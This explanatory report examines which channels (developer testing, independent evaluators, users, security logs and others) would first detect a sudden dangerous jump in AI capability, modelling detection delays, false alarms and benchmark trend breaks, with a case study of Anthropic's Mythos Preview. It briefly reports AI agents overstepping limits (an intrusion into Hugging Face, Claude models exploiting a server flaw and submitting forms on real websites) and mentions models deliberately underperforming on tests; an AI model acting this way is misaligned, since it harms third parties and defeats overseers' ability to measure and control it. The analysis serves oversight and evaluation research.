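# Which channels would first detect a sudden dangerous jump in AI capability

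## What counts as a jump, a channel and a detection

A capability jump is a rise in what an AI system can do that is clearly larger or earlier than the previous trend implied. It is dangerous when the new ability could do serious harm, for example by letting the system break into computer networks or help somebody make a biological weapon. The people who could respond (company leaders, boards, regulators, ministers) usually hear of such a rise from a tester, an employee, a customer or a victim rather than seeing it themselves. If the news takes too long to reach them, they may not act until after the harm has happened.

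An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Developers train it by running an enormous number of calculations over a body of data and adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference on AI safety, distinguishes the model from the AI system, which adds components such as a user interface or a content filter. In its glossary, an AI agent makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Its result depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that a tester uses to bring out the model's full ability. If the elicitation is poor, the result is only a lower bound on that ability, and the tester may mistake it for the upper limit.

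The choice of how big a rise counts as a jump is partly arbitrary. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in older technologies, measured each advance by how many years early it came. For example, if the record was 600 units five years ago, progress had been two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800, the device has made 100 years of progress in five and is 95 years early. AI Impacts ignored advances that were less than ten years early. AI trends are too short and too steep for that cut-off, so months are a better unit. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) uses months in its case about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and measures progress with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score.

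Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the growth one expected from past data. In AI Impacts' data on Royal Navy warships, tonnage jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876 relative to a linear or exponential trend, but never relative to a hyperbolic one.

### Four types of jump

Who can notice a jump depends on where it happens. The simplest case is a new model trained inside a company. Until the model is released, only the company's staff and any outsiders it gives access to can test it, though it may already be in use there.

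A latent capability is something an existing model can already do but that nobody has yet drawn out of it. A new prompt, tool or change to the surrounding software can reveal it without any change to the model. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) conceded in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that "we likely do not know the full scope" of what language models can do when prompted. One example they give is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. On mathematical word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters, so the ability went unused in those models until somebody tried the technique. Current systems still have latent capabilities. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which concerns software engineering, forecasts significant gains in usefulness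 in 2026 from fairly simple improvements to scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long job. Once a model is public, anyone with access to it could find a latent capability.

In the third type, a model acts outside its test environment and reaches real networks or people during what its developer believed was a contained exercise. The first evidence is then an event rather than a test score, and the affected organisation may have that evidence before the developer does. The 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is an example.

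The last type is an advance by a developer nobody was watching: a small firm, a foreign laboratory, or a group that has further trained a model whose parameters anyone can download. Outside evaluators have no agreement with such a developer, and regulators may not know it exists.

### Are jumps real?

Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether AI abilities arrive suddenly. Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if large models have it and small ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. Their clearest evidence came from arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero on short sums while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at about 2·10²² operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA rose similarly at about 10²³.

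Another of their cases poses a greater problem for forecasters. The largest GPT-3 could not beat chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same broad design and about eight times the computation, so GPT-3 had failed because of its scale.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these sharp rises come from the scoring. Suppose a model must produce an answer of *L* digits and gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, and errors are roughly independent, then

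accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*.

For five-digit answers, as the chance *p* of getting each digit right rises in equal steps from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. The score seems to jump even though the underlying skill has improved evenly. A short test exaggerates the effect because, with 20 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 3 percent will more often than not score zero, and its testers will report that the ability is absent.

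Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's outputs. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the curve became smooth, and when they added test questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, and found that over 92 percent appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

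Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring problem and thought it at best an incomplete explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading their paper as a claim that real jumps never happen. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) then reported that performance on two large multiple-choice exams began to improve only once the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain point. This held for continuous measures as well as for accuracy. A more recent overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the suddenness as contested.

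The dispute matters less for warning than it might seem, because much of what makes an ability dangerous is all-or-nothing. An intrusion that needs twenty correct steps fails if one of them goes wrong, so an all-or-nothing metric is the one that tracks the harm. The smooth measures described in the 2023 paper might still give earlier notice, because they can start to change while the pass rate is still zero. But someone has to be taking those measurements, and the people best placed to do so are inside the company, with full access to the model's internal probabilities.

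Steady progress can cross a line abruptly too. Computer chess is the standard example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth ten or more years of progress in the rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018, and only one worth four years, in 2008. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings determines their expected scores. A program that starts 250 Elo points behind a particular grandmaster and gains 50 every year can at first expect to score about 19 percent in a match. Ten years later it can expect about 81 percent, although no single year stands out.

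The same history shows that the answer depends on which level of skill one measures against. Machines had entered the human range by 1957 at the latest, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, but the best machine's rating did not pass the best human's until 2006. (Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997 did not settle the matter because it was a single match.) Programs took about half a century to cross the whole human range but only a few years to overtake any one player. A dangerous capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which stronger precautions become necessary, is more like one player's skill than the whole human range, and AI is improving much faster than chess programs did.

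Recent data also contain real breaks in trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four. The best fit across those three gave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a separate trend, with a one-off step upward followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so the break may cover a narrower range of abilities than it appears to.

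Later estimates are just as sensitive to method. METR, an independent evaluator in the United States, judged in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which also makes a jump harder to establish.

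### Six channels and five dates

A channel is a route by which evidence of a jump can reach someone outside the place where it arose. Six of them matter here:

- Developers test their own models, during training and after it, and see an unreleased model before anybody else.
- Independent evaluators, public or private, test models with whatever access the developer allows.
- Data on computing power, such as chip sales and the size of data centres, can show that somebody is able to train a very large model, though not what the model can do.
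- Researchers publish results, speak out, resign or leak.
- Users, and people who receive AI output without asking for it, run into behaviour that no test was looking for.
- Security logs at organisations under attack record what an intruder did, often with no sign that the intruder was an AI.

Intelligence analysts have long distinguished seeing evidence from understanding it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows their distinction between an indicator, a pattern that analysts decide in advance to look for, and an indication, documented evidence that the pattern has occurred. Analysts can fail to understand an indication when nobody has listed the matching indicator. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, gives the example of the Phoenix memo of summer 2001,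 which flagged suspicious people at Arizona flight schools but was fully understood only after September 11.

Five dates keep these events separate in every case:

1. Capability exists: the system could do the thing, whether or not anyone had tried.
2. First signal: the earliest dated trace that somebody saw or recorded.
3. Recognition: somebody understood what the signal meant.
4. Decision makers told: the news reached people able to stop, restrict or respond to the system.
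5. Public told.

The time from the first date to the third is the detection delay, and the time from the third to the fourth is the reporting delay. A signal of a jump that never happened is a false alarm.

The first date, when the capability began to exist, is usually the hardest to fix because competent observers can disagree about the same model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, concerned models as they stood on July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The first date was thus still a matter of judgement nearly four months later.

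An invented case shows why one date is not enough. A company finishes training a model on February 1 and releases it on March 1. Nobody knows that, with the right tools, the model can take over the controllers that run water pumps. On March 9, a technician at a water utility finds a strange run of commands in the logs, all correct on the first attempt, and files it as routine scanning. An independent evaluator builds better tools, gets the model to seize a replica controller on April 20, and is sure of the result by April 24. It tells the company the same day, tells the ministry on April 28, and publishes on May 12. The technician reads the news, goes back to the logs, and reports the old entry on May 30.

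The security log held the first signal, 42 days before the evaluator's test succeeded, but it was the last channel whose signal anyone recognized. Detection took 82 days from the end of training, and would have taken 36 if the technician had understood the log entry the day it appeared. Ranking channels by first signal would put security logs on top, while ranking them by recognition would put the evaluator there. Both rankings would be correct, but the first would support better reading of logs and the second would support earlier access for evaluators.

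### Which cases are missing

The cases in the following sections date from 2020 to 2026, and each has a public record with at least the two dates needed to measure a delay. This requirement biases the sample because it excludes jumps that nobody has noticed yet, whose delays are still growing. Typical delays across the known cases are therefore likely to be shorter than those across all jumps.

AI Impacts acknowledged a similar selection problem. It chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps and found substantial ones in 20 of 38. Because this selection made jumps look too frequent, AI Impacts treated the result as something like an upper bound on how common they are. In studies of detection, selection makes watchers look better at noticing jumps than they are.

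Public cases also over-represent the channels that publish their findings. Independent evaluators and academic researchers publish as part of their job. A company that catches a problem in an internal test and quietly fixes it may leave no public record, and an organisation that has suffered an intrusion has reasons to keep its logs private. Counting cases per channel would therefore partly measure how much each channel publishes. The cases are better evidence of what a channel can catch, and how long it took, than of the share of all jumps it would catch.

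Even when a case is well documented, the public may see little of the evidence. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers.

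## How long a jump would go unnoticed: models and calculations

The public record leaves out jumps that nobody noticed, so it cannot show how long one could stay hidden. Mathematical models can help, but they need figures that nobody has measured well, such as the chance that a test catches the capability it is designed to detect. Figures below without a named source are illustrative.

### Testing at intervals

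Suppose testers examine an AI model every *T* months, and each test has a probability *p* of catching a dangerous capability that is present. A capability that appears at a random moment waits *T*/2 months on average for the next test. That test may miss it, and so may the one after. The average number of misses before a success is (1 − *p*)/*p*, and each miss costs another *T* months. This gives

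mean delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

With a test every three months (companies' real intervals differ), the mean delay is 2.25 months if *p* is 0.8 and 6 months if *p* is 0.4. With annual tests, the mean delay is 9 months if *p* is 0.8, 24 months if *p* is 0.4, and 6 months even if the test is perfect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

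The formula simplifies to *T*(1/*p* − 1/2), which makes it easy to compare two ways of spending a testing budget. Starting from quarterly tests that catch 40 percent, testing twice as often cuts the mean delay from 6 months to 3, while doubling the catch rate cuts it to 2.25. Doubling the catch rate always shortens the delay more than doubling the frequency does, by a quarter of the original interval, so there is a good case for spending on elicitation before frequency.

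These calculations assume that each test has the same chance of catching a jump, however many tests have already missed it. That is false if all the tests share a blind spot. For example, a set of tests might always catch 40 percent of the possible dangerous capabilities and never catch the other 60 percent, perhaps because nobody gave the model the right tool. Its catch rate is also 40 percent, but after a year of quarterly tests, 60 percent of jumps would still be unnoticed, compared with 13 percent if the tests were independent. The mean delay across all jumps would be infinite, because repeating the tests would never find the rest.

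An auditor could easily miss this, because the track record of such a set of tests looks excellent. When the tests catch a jump, they do so at the first attempt, after 1.5 months on average.

Milder unevenness also lengthens the delay. If testers catch half of all capabilities with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.1, the average probability is still 0.4, but the mean delay rises from 6 months to about 16. Nearly all of that delay comes from the capabilities that are harder to catch.

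### A model of dangerous-capability testing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a more general model in which the chance of detection depends on how dangerous the AI system is. They place danger on a single scale, *y*, and order the tests by the level of danger each can reveal. The testers' estimate is the highest level any test has detected. In the model, tests never detect a level above the system's true one, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

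The quality of testing enters through a function *r*(*y*), the test sensitivity. It is the rate at which tests around level *y* succeed in showing that the system can reach that level. If the true level is *y*, the probability that the estimate is no higher than *x* is

*F*(*x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*),

with the integral running from *x* up to *y*. In words, the estimate stays below *x* only if every test between *x* and the true level comes up empty, and this becomes less likely the more sensitive those tests are. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the estimate falls short of the truth by about 1/*k* on average once the system is well above the bottom of the scale. Twice the sensitivity thus halves the bias.

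Bova and colleagues then chose some numbers purely for illustration. Danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one unit per time step, and the threshold that worries decision makers is at 5. They compared strong testing with weak testing that had a quarter of the sensitivity. With strong testing, the expected lag between the system crossing the threshold and the tests showing it was 0.5 steps. With weak testing it was 1.5 steps, and there was a chance of just under 10 percent that the tests would miss the crossing altogether. (Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results.)

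The results are much worse if the tests become less sensitive at the top of the scale. Bova and colleagues let the sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing is then about 10 percent with strong testing and 40 percent with weak testing. In the weak case, the integral is 0.5 × 1 from level 5 to 6 plus 0.1 × 4 from level 6 to 10, and exp(−0.9) is 0.41. The expected lag with weak testing still falls, from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because it counts only the crossings that the tests catch, and many that were caught late are now missed. If the threshold lies above the point where sensitivity drops, the chance of a miss exceeds 80 percent even with strong testing up to that point.

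They also tried the reverse, with little testing below level 6 and more above it. The expected lag grew by about one step, and testers badly underestimated the danger until the system had passed the threshold.

Danger rises steadily in these examples, but the formula also applies to a sudden jump. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, a system one unit above the threshold has a 39 percent chance of setting off at least one test above the threshold. A system that has jumped to four units above has an 86 percent chance, because more tests apply to it. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance for the larger jump falls to 55 percent. A large jump is therefore easier to notice than a small one, but much of that advantage depends on somebody having built tests for levels that no system had yet reached.

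Bova and colleagues doubt that anyone would build such tests. In their simulation of competition between developers, generous early funding produces good tests, and the bias shrinks for a while. Funding then falls as the rewards for a quick release grow, and the systems overtake the tests just past the danger threshold, after a period in which the risks seemed well understood. They advise splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests well above it, because testers who look only near the frontier may fail to anticipate a sharp rise, while those who look only at a distant threshold cannot see the trend leading up to it.

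The model assumes there are no false alarms. It measures lag in steps of AI progress, so converting a lag to months requires a separate forecast. It uses a single scale, so it cannot represent a system that is dangerous because it combines several moderate abilities. Bova and colleagues also discuss systems that deliberately underperform on tests and staff who explain away a warning when a deadline is close, but the equations include neither.

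The biggest gap is that nobody knows *r*(*y*) for real tests. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, and concluded that they could not readily infer sensitivities from them. The model is therefore better at showing which mistakes are serious than at predicting any actual delay. Kinniment and colleagues did report that measurement is getting harder, which is consistent with sensitivity falling at the top of the scale.

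### Many users against few testers

A test can miss a capability simply because the right prompt is rare. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 reveals a dangerous ability. The chance that *N* independent trials reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*N*.

If an ability appears in 1 of every 100,000 uses, testers who run 10,000 trials have about a 9.5 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and they would need about 300,000 trials to raise that chance to 95 percent. After release, the ability would appear about 100 times in 10 million uses.

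This difference in scale is realistic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. If one query in a thousand touched on the relevant subject, a service handling a billion queries a day would receive 10 million relevant ones in ten days.

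But an ability that shows up 100 times may still go unrecognised. If one user in 50 understands what has happened and reports it, the expected number of reports is two, and the chance of at least one is about 86 percent. If only one user in 1,000 does so, the chance drops to 9.5 percent, the same as for testers (assuming that testers always recognise what they find). In that case, users see the ability a thousand times as often as testers but are a thousand times less likely to recognise and report it, so their advantage in volume is cancelled out. Users also come later than testers, because they cannot try a model before its release.

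Testers can make up some of the difference. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured the probability that a prompt would produce a harmful answer, rather than just whether it had. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability. Many prompts that seem to fail have a small probability of producing a harmful answer, and these probabilities add up across a deployment. If prompt *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ).

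The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts. When transformed as −log(−log *p*), the highest values lie close to a straight line plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten highest values in a small test set and extended it to much larger ones. In experiments on instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of cases. Across their forecasts of the single most effective prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

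A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a deeper limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same source of prompts. Real users bring ideas, files and tools that no tester thought of, and extrapolating from the testers' own prompts cannot cover those. The users' advantage may therefore come more from variety than from volume.

### How often an alarm is real

The calculations so far leave out false alarms, which are signals a channel gives when no jump has happened. Because jumps are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real signals.

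A hypothetical channel gives one reading a week for two years, and a real jump occurs in one of the 104 weeks. The channel has a 90 percent chance of raising an alarm in the week of the jump and a 5 percent chance in each other week. Over the two years, it would raise an average of 0.9 true alarms and 103 × 0.05 = 5.15 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is 0.9/6.05, or about 15 percent.

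A 15 percent chance is low, but it is about fifteen times the chance before the alarm. At that level, a response is worth making if it would prevent more than about six times the harm it would cause if the alarm were false. An extra week of testing could easily meet that standard, but withdrawing a product that millions of people rely on might not.

A second channel can make the evidence for a jump much stronger. Before any alarm, the odds that a given week contains the jump are 1 to 103. An alarm multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18. If a second channel has the same error rates and is independent of the first, its alarm multiplies them by 18 again, giving odds of 324 to 103, or a probability of about 76 percent. However, requiring both alarms would catch only 81 percent of jumps, and decision makers would have to wait for the slower channel.

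Independence is a strong assumption, because two evaluators may use the same faulty benchmark, or two newspapers may rely on the same mistaken source. The value of a second alarm depends on how often the second channel gives a false alarm when the first has already given one. The table varies only this rate and keeps the second channel's sensitivity at 90 percent.

| Chance that the second channel repeats a false alarm | Chance that a double alarm is real |
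|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 76% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 90% | 15% |

In the bottom row, the second alarm adds nothing. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals rather than relying on any single metric. The table suggests choosing signals that are less likely to be wrong for the same reason, such as a benchmark score and a security log, which have little in common. A third benchmark that uses the same tools as the first two might add very little.

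### Finding a break in the trend

Benchmark data offer a way to test some of this on real numbers. A single benchmark is a poor instrument for it, because strong models soon score near 100 percent and weak ones score near zero, so it tells models apart only over a limited range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

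score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once, 1,324 of them from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that overlap with both. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same approach, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

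Ho and colleagues look for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models over time and estimating from the data the date where the lines meet. They count a change as an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds a set threshold.

In tests on simulated data, where the right answer was known, the method detected a doubling in the speed of progress across all models within two to three months when noise was moderate. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level multiplied the detection time by 4.1 on average. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration hardly mattered. Detection was 27 percent faster when progress accelerated in every model than when it accelerated in only a quarter of them.

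The same method raised many false alarms. On simulated histories with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm with a 38 percent false-alarm rate would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by only 2.6, compared with 18 in the weekly example. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it with other evidence, as a prompt for further investigation.

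On real data, Ho and colleagues' method placed a break in April 2024, when progress went from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, and they had set the threshold at two, so the detector would not have raised an alarm about what was probably a real change. They published this in December 2025, about 20 months after the break, but much of that gap reflects the time it took to invent the method and shouldn't count as the method's own delay. Epoch AI has reported a similar break in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, but dated it to October 2024, six months later, so even in hindsight the date of a break is uncertain by months.

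The public index shows why detection takes as long as it does. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch AI has measured progress at the frontier at 14 points a year. Its 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, runs from about 159 to 165, which is five months of progress at that rate. If the pace doubled, the frontier would pull away from the old trend by a little over one point a month, and would need nearly three months to move from the middle of such an interval to its upper edge. New data also arrive slowly. Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, so two or three months would bring one or two new points. (The errors of neighbouring models are partly shared, so comparing two recent models directly may be somewhat more precise than this suggests.)

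A large one-off jump is easier to see. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's score in August 2025 reaches about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months early. We can't tell from one score whether the trend has stepped up once or become steeper, which matters a great deal for predicting future scores.

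Telling those apart takes time. Epoch AI compared growth curves mainly by their error over the following six months, which can't be computed in full until those months have passed. Several accelerating curves did about equally well on each measure, so Epoch AI could say that progress had sped up but not exactly how fast it was going. The two-line method is also limited because it assumes a single breakpoint, and Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more continuous.

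The index is least reliable for the models in which a jump would appear. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to be included, so a system that scored above 90 percent on nearly every benchmark would have no index score until someone built harder tests. Epoch AI also lowers perfect scores to 99.9 percent before fitting, because on an S-shaped curve 100 percent corresponds to infinite capability. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on this choice. The choice could matter because on the curve for the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, 99.9 and 99.99 percent are about 11 index points apart, or more than nine months of progress, although a fit to many benchmarks would dampen the effect.

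A single index can also obscure a narrow jump. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied, and worse on one that involved images. If a model suddenly became much better only at breaking into networks, the index might barely change. Comparing the model's score on each benchmark with the score the index predicts would be a better way to detect such a jump.

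The public index also can't include a model until it is released or somebody publishes its scores. A company can run the same calculation on models that nobody outside has seen. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 used the company's own version of the index. According to Globaia, METR's estimate of progress was higher than the one Anthropic had published with a recent model, mainly because it included newer unreleased models.

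## Tests run inside the developing company

The company that trains a new model can examine it before anyone else. Its staff can test copies saved partway through training, inspect the model's internal activity, and work with versions that lack the usual safeguards. When a jump comes from a new model, the first signal will therefore probably be in the company's records, but staff may not understand it or tell anyone outside.

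### How the tests work

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview are a well-documented example. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic tested several snapshots from training, along with a "helpful-only" version that had no safeguards against harmful requests. Testers gave the model search tools and other software, studied its failures and rewrote their prompts. For each automated test of biological and chemical ability, they reported the highest score any snapshot reached.

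Tests with human participants are slower. In one, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had up to 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The model's "uplift" is the difference in performance between people who had the model and people who had only the internet. In another exercise, more than a dozen experts explored catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4.

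Because these human trials take so long, Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot and used the automated scores to argue that the final model was comparable to it. An ability that appeared late in training could go undetected if the automated tests also missed it.

### Alert thresholds and testing intervals

A model can keep improving between rounds of tests, so companies may set an alert threshold below the level they consider dangerous, leaving a safety buffer between the two. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets the alert at the point where a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round.

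According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, the early policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and a full round of tests at every fourfold increase. Anthropic later dropped both numbers. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example rate from the current policy, tests are about seven and a half months apart and the buffer lasts almost ten months. If growth speeds up, both periods shrink together, so the buffer still outlasts the gap between tests. The buffer fails if ability rises much more than the added compute would suggest, which is one form a capability jump can take.

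In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise one. It also lengthened the interval between tests of improvements made after the main training run from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of better ones. Under the formula in the previous section, if each quarterly test has a 40 percent chance of catching a capability, each half-yearly test needs a 67 percent chance to keep the mean delay the same.

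Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and the company still listed it as current on December 2. It sets a schedule for reports but not for tests. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months. Each report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so the first regular report to cover a model that staff started using just after that date could come about seven months later.

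Two rules can shorten that wait. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (a model pursuing aims or using methods its developer did not want) or from automated research. Because the 30 days begin only when the company reaches that judgement, the second rule limits how long it can take to report a jump to the public, but not how long it can take to notice one.

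Other developers have chosen different intervals. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). OpenAI's 2025 revision ties testing mainly to the planned release of new frontier models and has two alert levels, High and Critical. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI had classed as High for cybersecurity.

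Tests scheduled around a model's release give little protection against an unreleased model that employees already rely on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model, so far known only as Model 2, that was more capable than any it had released and that its staff were using heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

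### Who hears of a result

At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what to do about the model. They then share it promptly with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Until July 2026, Anthropic required that all staff with ordinary clearance receive it. The change protects sensitive research, but fewer people can now notice if a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence.

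Outside reviewers must see a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment.

The policy does not require Anthropic to tell a government about a test result, though the company deals with legal duties in separate documents. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, which goes a little further, the company aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety.

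Anthropic has told officials more than its policy requires. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models had, for example, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company briefed the White House and notified each agency, and it judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Anthropic told the agencies partly because they owned the websites, so the case is weak evidence about what it would tell officials about a dangerous ability that had not yet affected anyone.

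### Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

The best public record of a company detecting a capability jump in its own model concerns Anthropic's Mythos Preview. During training, staff saw early signs that the model would be very capable. They were worried enough that, for the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for harmful tendencies, before allowing wide internal use. An early version went into internal use on February 24, 2026. Anthropic has not published when the first signs appeared, so the first two of the five dates, when the capability began to exist and when somebody first saw a trace of it, can only be placed before February 24.

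Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect that day. The company's first Risk Report under the policy, also from February, treated the older Claude Opus 4.6 as the most capable model it discussed. The report, which is meant to tell the public about such risks, therefore left out the new model in the month employees began using it.

Anthropic recognized the jump in the following weeks, when tests showed how good the model was at breaking into software. It had done so by March 26, when Nolan told the company that a draft announcement was in an unsecured data store, among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, called it a step change, and said a small group of customers was already testing it.

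The public heard about the model by accident, 30 days after internal use began, because the company's publishing software made files public by default. The official announcement came on April 7, 42 days after internal use began. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the leak led Anthropic to announce the model earlier than planned. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It decided against a general release because of what its tests had shown about cybersecurity, although its own policy did not require this.

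It is harder to date when governments found out. Digital Watch reports that Anthropic briefed senior US officials, including officials at CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before the release, but gives no date. Customers had the model by March 26, so they may have known about it before the officials did. On April 7 itself, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of major banks to warn them. British financial regulators then began urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre on their own initiative.

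The system card lists government organisations among the outside testers and describes pre-release testing by METR and Epoch AI. This conflicts with another Digital Watch claim, that no independent technical authority had prior access to the model. Some officials may therefore have learned of the jump from their own tests.

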